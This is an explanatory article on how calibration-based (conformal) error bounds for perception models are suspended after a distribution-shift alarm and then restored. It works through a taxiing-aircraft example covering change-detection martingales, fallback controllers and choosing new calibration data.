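# Restoring calibration-based guarantees after a detected distribution change

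## What does a calibration-based guarantee promise, and what does an alarm change?

A calibration-based guarantee is a statistical bound on the error of a predictive model. Engineers run the model on recorded cases with known answers, measure its error on each, and use those errors to compute a limit that the next error will probably not exceed. The method is attractive for neural networks because it needs no theory of how the model works, but it does need new cases to resemble the recorded ones. Because weather changes and equipment ages, operators often add a monitor, a program that compares incoming data with the records and raises an alarm when the two stop matching. After an alarm, operators no longer have grounds to rely on the guarantee. To restore one, they have to find data that represent the new conditions, compute a new bound from them, and decide when to rely on it.

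### Reading a bound off past errors

A widely used way to build such a guarantee is split conformal prediction, which goes back to work by Vladimir Vovk and collaborators in the early 2000s. It starts from a finished model and n labelled cases that played no part in training it. Each case receives a score, a number for how badly the prediction missed. When the model predicts a single quantity, the usual score is the absolute difference between prediction and truth. The n cases together form the calibration set. The user then chooses α, the miss rate that seems tolerable, sorts the scores from smallest to largest, and takes the k-th smallest as the bound, where

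k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. The probability that a new score stays within the bound is the coverage, and α is the miscoverage. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, prove that coverage is at least 1 − α for any model, however poor, and any size of calibration set, provided that the old cases and the new one are exchangeable.

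Cases are exchangeable if reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one fixed distribution are exchangeable, and so are some dependent cases. For example, if one camera with an unknown tilt films every run, the shared tilt makes the runs dependent, but every ordering of them is equally probable.

The proof ranks the n old scores and the new one together from smallest to largest, assuming that no two are equal. Under exchangeability, the new score is equally likely to have any of the n + 1 ranks. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Quantum Machine Learning* (2025) gives the intuition that the new case has no special status among the old ones. The probability that the new score has rank k or lower is therefore k/(n + 1), which the formula for k makes at least 1 − α. The new score has rank k or lower exactly when it does not exceed the k-th smallest old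 score, which is the bound.

The argument assumes exchangeability but nothing about the size of the errors or the shape of their distribution, so a bad model gets a large bound. A change in conditions can break exchangeability.

### An aircraft taxiing in dry weather

One example is a camera-guided aircraft modelled on TaxiNet, a real system that Boeing supplied to researchers in Berkeley. They tested it in a flight simulator for *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020). A neural network uses each image from a forward-facing camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's heading angle and how far it is to the left or right of the runway's centreline. A handwritten controller turns these estimates into steering. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft keep within 1.5 m of the centreline.

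The figures from here on are invented for illustration. An operator records 199 independent taxi runs in dry weather, with an accurate reference position alongside the camera's estimates, and scores each run by its largest position error. With α = 0.05, k = ⌈200 × 0.95⌉ = 190. The 190th smallest score is 0.8 m, so 0.8 m is the bound; nine of the recorded runs did worse. The probability that the next dry run stays within 0.8 m is 190/200, or 95%. (Aviation would ask for far more. The round figure keeps the arithmetic short.)

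Engineers have separately verified that the controller keeps the aircraft on the runway as long as the camera's position error stays below 1.0 m. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) reports a real verification of this kind for a taxiing controller, using bounds on the camera's error at a stated coverage (0.997 in one of the comparisons). In the invented case, the two results together imply that the aircraft as a whole is safe with probability at least 95% during a run on a dry runway, and the bound on the camera's error is 0.2 m below what the controller can tolerate.

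Each run gets one score, even though the camera delivers many images a second, because images from the same run show the same runway in the same light, so an image from a new run is not exchangeable with them. In *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) used records of turbofan engines to measure the effect of drawing calibration data from single measurements instead of whole engines. Coverage on unseen engines fell by 2 to 6 percentage points, but the prediction intervals were 10–30% narrower, which made the model look better.

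### What the 95% is an average of

Suppose that many operators each record 199 dry runs and compute a bound. One happens to record an easy set and gets a bound of 0.7 m, which covers 93% of later runs. Another gets 0.9 m, which covers 97%. The coverage that a particular calibration set delivers is called its training-conditional coverage. The usual guarantee controls only the mean of this coverage over all such calibration sets, not its spread, as *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) makes explicit. With 199 independent runs the spread is modest, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, but it grows quickly when fresh data are scarce. Independence matters because exchangeability alone is not enough to keep training-conditional coverage close to its mean, as Angelopoulos and colleagues note.

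The 95% is also an average over kinds of run. If one run in ten takes place in low sun, coverage of 68% in low sun and 98% otherwise averages 95% overall. This gap doesn't show in the overall figure until the mixture changes. If half the runs were in low sun, the same bound would cover only 83%.

Rain can cause covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the relation between input and outcome stays the same. For example, dim, glossy images that were rare in dry weather can become common. Rain can also cause concept shift, in which the relation itself changes. A film of water on the lens bends the light, so an image that used to come from an aircraft on the centreline now comes from one half a metre to the left of it. A real shower would probably cause some of each. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical parallel, a model that predicts sepsis from patients' records.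 A much older group of patients than in the training data is a covariate shift, and a new microbe that hits children unusually hard is a concept shift. The difference matters for recovery because dry-weather records keep some value if only the inputs have changed and the old and new inputs overlap.

How far coverage falls depends heavily on that overlap. Lawal and colleagues tested twelve methods on seven engineering datasets. When the new conditions still overlapped with the old, the average coverage of plain split conformal prediction with a 95% target fell from 0.95 to 0.89. When the conditions were outside the training range or belonged to a new regime, such as an unseen engine fault, average coverage was between 0.40 and 0.75 for the eleven methods that always return an interval.

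### How a monitor raises an alarm

A smeared lens or a repainted centreline is harder to notice than rain, so monitors look for changes in the data. *Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) builds a monitor from the same fact about ranks that proves coverage. In one version, the program computes p after each run, the share of all scores so far that are at least as large as the newest one, with a random rule for ties. If the runs are exchangeable, every rank is equally likely, so p is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and independent of its earlier values.

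A gambler who doubts this can bet against it, starting with a capital of 1. Each run multiplies the capital by a betting function of p whose average is exactly 1 when p is evenly spread. One such function is 1.5 − p, which increases the capital when p is small, meaning that the newest run is among the worst on record. As long as nothing has changed, the game is fair and the expected capital stays at 1, so a large capital is evidence of a change. A running capital of this kind is called a test martingale.

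By Ville's inequality, a gambler who starts a fair game with a capital of 1 has a probability of at most 1/c of ever reaching c. If the probability were higher, a gambler who stopped at c would have an expected capital above 1, which a fair game does not allow. An operator who sets the alarm threshold at 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever seeing a false alarm, however long the monitor runs.

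That protection delays the alarm. The function 1.5 − p can multiply the capital by at most 1.5 per run, and eleven such gains make about 86, so a gambler with a capital of 1 needs at least twelve runs to pass 100, even if every rainy run is worse than anything in the records. In practice the delay is often longer, because the capital shrinks before the change. If it has fallen to 0.01, passing 100 takes at least 23 runs. In the experiments of Vovk and colleagues, in which a stream of white wines switched to red, the median delay at a threshold of 100 ranged from 29 to 720 bottles, depending on the prediction algorithm and the score. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, show that the delay of a standard test martingale can grow in proportion to the length of the quiet period before the change. They instead open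 a new bet at every point in time and pool the results, so that the delay grows only logarithmically. In one simulation with a late change, this cut the delay by a factor of about 350.

Many monitors give up the lifetime cap on false alarms and aim for a long average run length, the expected time to a false alarm when nothing has changed. The CUSUM procedure, for instance, compares the gambler's capital with its lowest earlier level, so losses during a long quiet spell don't delay a later alarm. With a threshold of 10,000 on that ratio, the average run length is at least 10,000 runs. A finite average run length is incompatible with Ville's kind of control, because it makes a false alarm certain eventually if nothing changes. As Bhattacharyya and Ramdas point out, a cap below 100% on the chance of any false alarm means that the monitor may never go off, which makes the average run length infinite.

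A long average run length can also hide a high chance of an early false alarm. A device that raises a false alarm on the first run half the time, and otherwise on run 19,999, has an average run length of 10,000. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, describes the class of procedures that rule this out. For these procedures, which include CUSUM-style monitors, the chance of a false alarm within t runs is at most t divided by the threshold, so at most 1% for the first 100 runs at a threshold of 10,000. Operators who think in seasons or contracts can use a compromise, a cap on the chance of a false alarm up to a fixed horizon, which *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026) lists beside these two criteria.

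All of these figures depend on assumptions about the scores, and a careless choice of scores can invalidate them before any rain falls. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Premise Is the Problem*, studied monitors of forecasts that look 96 steps ahead, where consecutive forecasts share 95 of their 96 target values. In a simulation without any change, a test martingale crossed its threshold in 2 or 3 of 60 trials when the forecasts' targets did not overlap, about what Ville's inequality allows at the 5% level they used. With overlapping targets, it crossed in 58 or 59. An aircraft monitor that scored every image separately would risk similar false alarms.

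### What an alarm leaves open

Suppose the capital passes 100 during an afternoon of taxiing. The operator now has good reason to doubt that the recent runs are exchangeable with the 199 in the calibration set. But as Saha and Ramdas (2026) note in *Distribution-free changepoint localization after sequential change detection*, an alarm may be false, and a genuine one shows only that the change came at some earlier time. Finding that time from the records is a separate statistical problem.

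The 1% bound from Ville's inequality applies to the probability that a monitor ever raises an alarm when nothing has changed. The probability that a given alarm is false can be much higher. Suppose 1,000 aircraft each have their own monitor, and conditions change for ten of them. The other 990 could produce about ten false alarms, so even if every real change sets off its monitor, about half of all the alarms could be false.

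An alarm caused by a real distribution change also does not show that coverage has fallen. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, followed eight supply-chain classification tasks through the COVID-19 pandemic, all with the same cut-off dates and a coverage target of 90%. Coverage dropped by 0.1 percentage points on one task and by 77.1 on another. Standard measures of distribution shift detected a change in all eight tasks, but their values had almost no correlation with the size of the coverage drop.

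*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) provides the theory behind such results. It bounds the loss of coverage by how far the distribution of the *scores* has moved, regardless of how much the raw inputs have changed. Rain can alter every pixel of sky and grass but leave the position errors nearly the same. Suppose the runs are independent and rain changes the probability of any event concerning a run's score by at most 2 percentage points. Then the probability that the score is at most 0.8 m also falls by no more than 2 points, so coverage is still at least 93%. A shift can also increase coverage. In a simulation in *Bayes with No Shame* (2026), new cases came more often from a region where outcomes vary little, and coverage under the old bound rose from 0.900 to 0.946. The bound was still safe, but wider than necessary.

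One response is to build monitors that react only to harmful changes. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) argues for a warning only when a chosen measure of risk, such as the rate of errors above 0.8 m, has risen by a statistically significant amount. Such an alarm is much better evidence that coverage has fallen. However, the monitor needs true positions for at least some of the new runs, and an aircraft in ordinary service may have no reference instrument on board to measure them. A monitor that uses only the images doesn't need true positions, but it also goes off for harmless changes.

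The alarm is evidence against the theorem's premise, but the conclusion may still be true. Coverage in the rain could be 96% or 40%. The operator no longer has the reason to believe the 95% figure, and a safety argument depends on that reason as much as on the number. It is therefore sensible to suspend the guarantee before anyone has shown that the errors have grown.

The change point is when the data distribution changes, which nobody observes directly. The alarm is when the monitor declares a change. Restoration is when a new guarantee takes effect, and the suspension is the period between alarm and restoration. The riskiest period is between the change point and the alarm, because the aircraft still operates on the dry-weather bound with no warning that it may no longer hold. If rain has cut coverage to 70% and the alarm comes 20 runs after the change point, the operator should expect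 six of those runs to have gone beyond 0.8 m, where the guarantee allowed for one.

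## What can a system safely do while its guarantee is suspended?

After an alarm, the aircraft's brakes, steering and camera still work, but the operator can no longer rely on the 0.8 m bound. To keep the aircraft moving, the operator needs another safety argument, based on an assumption that the rain gives no reason to doubt. The options, from most function kept to least, are to widen the error bound, reject some camera images, hand control to a simpler system, or stop somewhere safe. All of them must be prepared before the alarm, because a failing camera may leave only seconds to react.

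### Widening the bound

The aircraft can carry on almost as before if a larger bound covers both the old and new conditions. Robust conformal prediction supplies such a bound. In *Robust Validation*, Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020) start with the same recorded scores as split conformal prediction but look for a bound that holds under every distribution within a stated distance of the recorded one.

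The worst case is easy to calculate because coverage depends only on whether a score falls above or below the bound, so it is enough to know how much probability a shift of the stated size could move from below to above. Cauchois and colleagues prove that the robust bound is a higher quantile of the same scores, and that its level depends on the distance and on α but not on the shape of the score distribution. One simple measure of distance is total variation, the largest change in the probability of any event. Under this measure, a shift of size ε lowers coverage by at most ε, as in the earlier example of rain. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) gives this result as a special case of the robust method.

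In the invented taxiing example, suppose the operator assumes that rain shifts the scores by at most 2 percentage points. To keep 95% coverage in the rain, the bound needs 97% coverage in dry weather, so the operator uses the score with rank ⌈200 × 0.97⌉ = 194 instead of 190. If that score is 0.9 m, taxiing can continue because the controller tolerates errors up to 1.0 m. An allowance of 4 points raises the rank to 198 and the bound to, say, 1.3 m, which exceeds the controller's tolerance. With an allowance of 5 points, there is no finite bound, because a shift of that size could give one run in twenty an arbitrarily large error.

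The new assumption is how far the data have moved, which an alarm doesn't measure. Cauchois and colleagues propose choosing this distance by a method they describe as heuristic. They search the recorded data for groups of inputs with unusually large errors and pick a distance large enough to cover those groups too. This protects the operator if rain is no worse than the hardest dry conditions, such as low sun. But dry records contain no information about the effect of a film of water on the lens. Underestimating the distance reduces coverage only gradually. With an allowance of 2 points and a true shift of 7, coverage is still at least 90%. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) gives a tighter bound for operators who can limit covariate shift and concept shift separately.

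Another way to keep using the camera is to correct its estimates. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses recorded data to work out which true states could have produced each output of a perception system. In a driving simulator, the controllers handled all 54 scenarios safely when they received the true state, but only nine with learned perception. The correction kept those nine safe and made 33 of the other 45 safe. In the remaining 12, the true state was outside the set inferred from the recorded data, so the method failed for the same reason that a calibrated bound does.

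### Refusing some inputs

A system can also abstain from using camera images that look untrustworthy and fall back on something else. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) describes two versions for TaxiNet, both with a detector that flags images likely to cause failure. In one, the aircraft takes its position from GPS whenever the detector flags an image. In the other, it slows down a little with each flagged image until a good one arrives, and stops if none does. Both versions assume that the detector still recognises bad images in the new conditions. Even in the experiments, the detector flagged at least one harmless image.

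A system can also use the size of a prediction set to decide when to abstain. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) simulated a small robot as a taxiing aircraft. They divided its position and heading into 15 states and used conformal prediction to turn each image into a set of states that probably contained the true one. A filter then allowed the robot to go left, right or straight only if that action was safe for every state in the set. If the set includes both the left and right edges of the taxiway, there may be no such action, and the robot is stuck.

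Raising the coverage from 95% to 99% or 99.5% made failures rarer but enlarged the sets, so the robot got stuck more often. At 95% it completed more runs than a robot whose filter treated the camera's estimate as correct, but at the higher levels it completed fewer. Widening the sets to allow for rain should have the same effect. Scarbro and colleagues do not specify what a stuck robot should do, but suggest taking another camera reading, halting or calling a human operator.

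Calling a human works if few machines need help at once, but a change in conditions can affect a whole fleet together. On a Saturday in December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened many of its traffic lights. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's driverless taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, treating them as four-way stops. Some cars also asked staff for confirmation, and the sudden rise in requests created a backlog, which delayed answers and added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced these checks early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. Remote help also needs a working connection, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut knocked out cellular networks.

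### Handing over to a simpler controller

In the Simplex architecture, a capable but unproven controller runs the system as long as a monitor judges this safe. Otherwise, a simple, verified controller takes over. *GURU* (2026) credits the idea to a 2001 paper by Sha and lists later uses in flight control and spacecraft. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) explains that its original purpose was to let engineers try out new controllers on safety-critical systems. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) requires only that the simple controller can keep the system safe or bring it back to safety, so it does not have to do the same job as the capable one. A backup for the taxiing aircraft could follow the runway at walking pace using GPS.

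When using a backup controller, the operator assumes that it behaves as verified and that the monitor switches to it while it can still recover. If the backup can recover from only a few states, the monitor has to switch early, which loses much of the better controller's performance. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for mobile robots that eases this limit by switching between several verified controllers prepared in advance. During operation, the system works out where each one is safe in the current context.

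Simplex is harder to apply when the fault is in perception. A classical monitor switches to a backup when the vehicle comes near the edge of its safe region, but an aircraft with a smeared camera lens may estimate that it is on the centreline while it rolls towards the grass. A backup that uses the same camera has the same problem. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), which applies the architecture to perception, warns that duplicates of a learned component can share its faults and therefore favours backups with different algorithms or sensors. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) found that most studies of perception monitors go no further than the alert, and that the usual next step in complex vehicles is to hand control to a human driver or brake hard.

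### Keeping a safe stop within reach

Stopping gives up the task, but a parked aircraft needs little from its sensors because it does not have to know where it is. Coming to a stop is harder, because the aircraft keeps rolling while it brakes, possibly without a usable position estimate. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, designed a controller that always leaves room for such a stop. In model predictive control (MPC), the controller uses a model of the vehicle's motion to plan several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again.

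The method needs a fallback measurement that remains accurate without learned perception. For the aircraft, this is speed, which onboard encoders measure. Speed alone does not reveal where the aircraft is, so engineers also have to find a recovery set. This is a set of safe states that the vehicle never leaves, under any disturbance within known limits, if it follows a recovery policy, a control rule that uses only the fallback measurement. The aircraft's recovery set contains all states in which it is stationary and within 6 m of the centreline, and its policy is to keep braking. A drone's recovery set could be the ground in an empty field.

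At every step the controller makes a normal plan, which pursues the task, and a fallback plan, which leads to the recovery set. It considers every perception error within a chosen limit and every disturbance within the known limits, and calculates R_k, the set of all states that the vehicle could be in after k steps of the fallback plan. The plan must satisfy

R_k ⊆ X for k = 0, …, T, and R_{T+1} ⊆ X_R

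where X is the set of safe states and X_R the recovery set. In words, the vehicle stays safe throughout and reaches the recovery set within T + 1 steps.

Both plans must begin with the same command, so after carrying it out, the vehicle is still following its fallback plan. If the alarm comes at the next step, the vehicle carries out the rest of that plan. If there is no alarm, the controller has to find a new pair of plans. The rest of the old fallback plan, followed by the recovery policy, is always a suitable new fallback. By repeating this argument, Sinha and colleagues prove that the vehicle stays safe as long as the perception error does not exceed the chosen limit before the alarm.

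One simulation of Fallback-Safe MPC shows why a system has to plan for its fallback during normal operation. A drone had to cross a strip of ground where it must not land, such as a busy road. With this method, it slowed down before the strip and crossed only after finding a plan that could end with a landing on the far side. A comparison drone looked for a landing place only after its vision had failed, and it landed on the strip.

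### Calibrating the monitor

The proof requires an alarm no later than the first perception fault, meaning the first error above the chosen limit. The monitor in the earlier taxiing example scores runs only after they finish, so it cannot stop an aircraft halfway down the runway. Sinha and colleagues use a monitor that checks every time step. Because this monitor cannot measure the perception error directly, it uses an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and rebuild images. An autoencoder trained on images from clear mornings tends to rebuild unfamiliar images badly, so the difference between the original and rebuilt images serves as an anomaly score.

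To choose the alarm threshold, engineers record runs with known true positions. From each run with a fault, they keep the anomaly score at the moment of the first one. They then set the threshold so that only about a share δ of these scores lies below it. With m recorded faults, the argument about ranks behind conformal prediction limits the probability that the monitor misses a fault in a new run to

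δ + 1/(m + 1) + TV

where TV is the total variation distance between the data at first faults during calibration and in operation. Later faults do not matter, because a timely alarm has already started the fallback by then. Each run therefore contributes at most one score, which avoids the problem of dependent images from the same run.

The formula also determines how many faults the engineers have to record. If TV is zero, a limit of 5% on missed faults requires more than 1/0.05 − 1 = 19 recorded faults, and a limit of 1% requires more than 99. With fewer, the monitor can meet the limit only by raising the alarm all the time.

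### The taxiing experiment

Sinha and colleagues tested the whole system in X-Plane 11, a photorealistic flight simulator. They trained the camera's neural network on 40,000 labelled images from clear mornings. In a preliminary demonstration without a fallback, rain began 20 seconds into each of 20 runs, and the aircraft left the runway every time.

The main test used 100 calibration runs and 900 test runs. Each run had a one-in-three chance of trouble, which the simulator drew from seven types, including darkness, rain, snow and motion blur. The trouble began after 13 to 19 seconds and built up over five seconds to a random severity. A position error above 1.3 m or a heading error above 7 degrees counted as a fault.

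The share of faults the monitor missed stayed below the theoretical limit at every setting. False positives (fallbacks in fault-free runs) were close to zero for limits as low as 5%. With the limit at 10%, no aircraft left the runway. More than 80% of the runs that the fallback cut short would otherwise have failed. Sinha and colleagues attribute the unnecessary stops to the imperfect anomaly score.

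The experiment shows that an operator can obtain a useful safety guarantee from 100 calibration runs without retraining the camera's network. But the calibration and test runs came from the same mixture of weather, so the total variation distance between their distributions was zero by design. The aircraft also had a wide runway, no traffic behind it and a perfectly accurate speed measurement.

### Later versions

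Choosing recovery sets by hand is impractical for a robot that moves through a city. FORTRESS, the system presented in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025), uses AI models that interpret images and text for part of this work. It regularly queries one model for possible destinations, such as empty flat roofs, and stores the answers because a query can take several seconds. Another model lists possible dangers in advance, and FORTRESS compares descriptions of nearby places with that list while planning a route.

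FORTRESS makes fallbacks available in more places, but with weaker assurance. Some of the landing spots it suggested were close to people or cars. On data from a walking robot in a room under construction, its balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on safe and unsafe descriptions) ranged from 0.66 to 0.90, depending on which language model compared the descriptions. It also depends on a separate monitor to trigger the fallback.

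*Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) focuses on when to switch to a recovery controller. Before deployment, engineers certify a tube of states around a reference path. From any state in the tube, the recovery controller can bring the robot back. The robot does not normally have to follow the path, but it has to stay inside the tube. During operation, the system measures the robot's distance from the path and uses how that distance is changing to decide when recovery must begin.

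### When no safe fallback exists

Every option after the wider bound needs a fallback, and some situations have no suitable one. Emergency braking can be dangerous on a motorway, according to the 2024 survey of perception monitors. An aircraft that stops on an active runway avoids running onto the grass, but the next aircraft to land could hit it. The safety of stopping can also depend on how many other vehicles stop. During the San Francisco power cut, stopped robotaxis blocked traffic, and Axios raised the prospect of hundreds of them standing still in an earthquake or fire. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the event was an "operational management failure" and that Waymo should have suspended its service as soon as the cars had trouble.

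Some systems have a last resort with no proof that it works. The driving system in *AutoAgent0* (2026) checks each planned recovery manoeuvre and brakes if none passes, but the braking does not have to pass the same check. A system can also be unsafe even if it rarely uses its fallback. In a test of adaptive cruise control in *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026), the system used its fallback in only 1.36% of time steps, yet 31 of 180 runs were unsafe. The emergency fallback could leave the safety condition violated.

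Fallback-Safe MPC keeps the system out of places where it would have no fallback plan, as with the drone that waited at the road. This slows operation even when nothing goes wrong, and it makes some tasks impossible. The safety proof applies only if a fallback plan exists at the start.

### Changes that the monitor was not built for

The monitor replaces one calibrated guarantee with another. Its threshold comes from recorded faults, so it can miss new kinds of fault. Suppose a quarter of the faults in operation are of a type absent from the calibration runs. The total variation distance between the two fault distributions is then at least 0.25, so a 5% limit on missed faults rises to at least 30%. Knocking the camera slightly out of line could cause such a fault. The autoencoder would not flag the images as unusual, but every position estimate would be wrong.

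Later monitors have the same weakness. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) guarantees that a monitor will usually recognise a chosen condition, but only if every calibration run contains an example of that condition and future runs are exchangeable with the recorded ones. FORTRESS calibrates its thresholds on descriptions of safe situations, so it needs no recorded failures. This calibration limits how often it rejects a safe place, but not how often it accepts a dangerous one.

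A change can also undermine the monitor and the fallback together. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns that a shared sensing or timing failure can invalidate both. For example, the same rain that blurred the camera could make the aircraft's wheels skid, distorting the speed measurement, and could increase the stopping distance beyond what the fallback plan allows. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) therefore recommends that designers report which sensors a fallback depends on, how much delay it can tolerate, and in which states it can safely stop. Operators can use this information to look for events that would disable several safeguards at once.

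### The cost of a false alarm

A monitor that stops the aircraft at every doubtful image is safe but useless. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) treats needless interventions as a loss of availability, the share of time in which the system can do its job. The size of the loss depends on how long each suspension lasts. Suppose an airport handles 500 taxi runs a day with a monitor that raises a false alarm every 10,000 runs on average, and each alarm suspends automatic taxiing for two days. Automatic taxiing would run for about 20 days between suspensions, so it would be unavailable for 2 days in every 22, or about 9% of the time, even if conditions never changed.

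Raising the threshold makes false alarms rarer but delays real ones. With the betting function 1.5 − p and a CUSUM monitor, a threshold of 100,000 instead of 10,000 guarantees an average of at least 100,000 runs between false alarms. But a real change then takes at least 29 rainy runs to set off the alarm, instead of 23. The monitor in Fallback-Safe MPC has a similar tradeoff, because a lower limit on missed faults requires a lower anomaly threshold, which more harmless images will exceed.

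Some needless interventions come from the design of the fallback rather than from the monitor. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, compare three methods that check whether a backup manoeuvre would work. Such a check can make the system intervene when the backup would fail, even if the normal controller would have stayed safe. One method, model predictive shielding, considers only a switch to the backup at the next update. Another, gatekeeper, looks for the latest time when a switch would still be safe. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper leaves the normal controller alone in every state where model predictive shielding does, and possibly in more.

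Operators can also make each false alarm less disruptive. Fallback-Safe MPC has no rule for returning to normal operation, so a single false alarm ends the run. The TaxiNet aircraft slows down with each flagged image and stops only if the flags continue, so an isolated false alarm delays it only slightly. This response is suitable only if the aircraft can safely keep rolling while it waits for a better image.

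## Which recorded data belong to the new conditions?

To end a suspension, the operator needs a new calibration set, and the log of recent runs is the first place to look. Alarms are usually late, so the log already contains some rainy runs by the time one sounds. It also contains dry runs, and nobody recorded where the rainy ones begin. Suppose a reference instrument measured the true position on every run, so that each run has a score. The operator still has to decide how far back to go. Going back too far mixes dry runs into the new calibration set, while stopping too soon leaves out rainy runs, which are scarce.

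### How leftover dry runs reduce coverage

In the invented taxiing example, suppose the operator recalibrates on the latest 199 runs, again with α = 0.05, so the new bound is the 190th smallest score. Unknown to the operator, 100 of these runs took place before the rain, and all 100 have scores below the bound. The bound is therefore the 90th smallest of the 99 wet scores. By the usual argument about ranks, coverage for the next wet run is 90/100, or 90% instead of 95%. If only 40 of the runs were dry, again all with scores below the bound, the bound would be the 150th smallest of 159 wet scores, and coverage would be 150/160, or 93.75%.

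Barber and colleagues prove that if a share ε of the calibration data comes from other distributions, miscoverage rises to at most α/(1 − ε), whatever those distributions are. *Conformal Robust Set Estimation* (2026) gives a very short proof, illustrated here with α = 5%. If new runs came from the same mixture of dry and wet runs as the calibration set, at most 5% of them would exceed the calibrated bound. If half of that mixture is wet, at most 10% of the wet runs can exceed it, even if every miss happens in the rain.

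An operator who knew an upper limit on the share of dry runs could compensate with a smaller α. With at most 100 dry runs among the 199, α = 0.025 raises the rank from 190 to 195. In the worst case, this is the 95th smallest of the 99 wet scores, which restores 95% coverage. But the alarm does not provide such a limit.

The harm from leftover data also depends on whether the old or new conditions are harder. *Split Conformal Prediction under Data Contamination* (Clarkson, Xu and colleagues, 2024) models the contaminating scores as coming from a second distribution. If they tend to be larger than the clean scores, coverage stays at or above its target and the bound is only wider than necessary. If they tend to be smaller, coverage can fall below the target. Leftover dry runs are therefore dangerous when rain begins, because their scores are smaller. When the runway dries again, leftover wet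 runs will make the new bound too wide but not unsafe.

### Runs selected by the alarm

Even if the operator could remove every dry run, the wet runs before the alarm would not be a fair sample of taxiing in rain. The betting function 1.5 − p increases the monitor's capital only when a run's error is in the worse half of the record, so the run that triggers the alarm is always one of these. The runs just before it also tend to have large errors, because the alarm comes sooner if the first few wet runs happen to be bad. A bound computed from these runs will tend to be too large.

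The recalibrated bound can also be too small. The monitor that Vovk and colleagues used for their wine data bets on unusually small scores as well as unusually large ones. A chance streak of accurate runs can set off such a monitor when nothing has changed, and an operator who recalibrates on that streak gets a bound that later runs will often exceed. Saha and Ramdas (2025), in *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization*, cite earlier work on this kind of bias that corrects estimates of a new mean after a CUSUM alarm, though only for particular families of distributions and very long records.

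### Starting from a known time

The simplest remedy is to discard every run up to the alarm. The decision to raise the alarm depends only on those runs, so if the runs are independent, it carries no information about later ones, which are ordinary draws from the current conditions. This is true even after a false alarm, when the runway is still dry and the later runs are recorded in dry conditions.

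Discarding all data recorded before the alarm also discards the wet runs among them. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas show that the delay of a standard conformal CUSUM monitor can grow with the square root of the average run length. For an average run length of 10,000, that means a delay on the order of 100 runs. With one of their faster monitors, fewer wet runs are recorded before the alarm, so fewer are lost.

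If the operator knows the date of the change from another source, such as a work order for repainting the centreline, recalibration can start at that date without using the scores to select data. Li (2026) studied such cases in *Announced Breaks Separate Conformal Reliability from Frequency Calibration*. For example, Australia's electricity market moved to five-minute settlement on 1 October 2021, and a 90% interval based on earlier forecast errors covered only 51.5% of the next 400 days. For a forecaster who needs the next interval to be right, Li recommends emptying the calibration set on the announced date and refilling it with new scores.

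In a simulation with a large change, this restart brought coverage to within 3.5 percentage points of 90% on average by the 50th forecast. The best of five methods that respond to a change only through their own errors was off by 5.2 points. The restart did worse on two real series with smaller changes, beating two of the five methods after a market reform and none after a central bank's policy decisions. If an announced change never happens, a restart discards data that are still valid. The error in the interval's width can then grow with the square root of the ratio of the full history to the part kept, so keeping 50 of 200 scores would roughly double it.

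A change caused by rain is harder to date than one caused by a market reform, because nobody announces when a camera lens becomes smeared. A weather station may record the first drops several runs before the lens is wet.

### Searching backwards from the present

At the end of their paper, Vovk and colleagues suggest choosing data to retrain a model by running a test martingale backward from the newest data until it detects a loss of exchangeability. In the taxiing example, the martingale's capital would stay low while the test compared wet runs with other wet runs, then grow once it reached the dry runs, whose small errors would stand out.

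Like the forward monitor, this backward test has a delay. With the same threshold and betting function, it could continue a dozen or more dry runs past the change before stopping. An operator who accepted every run up to that point would contaminate the new calibration set with those dry runs.

A cruder way to estimate when the change happened needs no second test. *Optimal Training of the Online Newton Algorithm based on Conformal CUSUM* (Grava and Vrins, ESANN 2026) describes a method that, after each CUSUM alarm, takes the time of the lowest capital before the alarm as the estimated change point and refits the prediction model to the data recorded since then.

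They tested this on a simulated regression problem of 2,000 steps with an abrupt change halfway. Over 500 simulations, the method's mean squared error after the change was 1.20. It was 0.62 for a version that knew the true change point and 74.23 for one that never reset. But in the first 100 steps after the change, a simpler method that corrects itself after every large error did slightly better (9.25 against 9.67).

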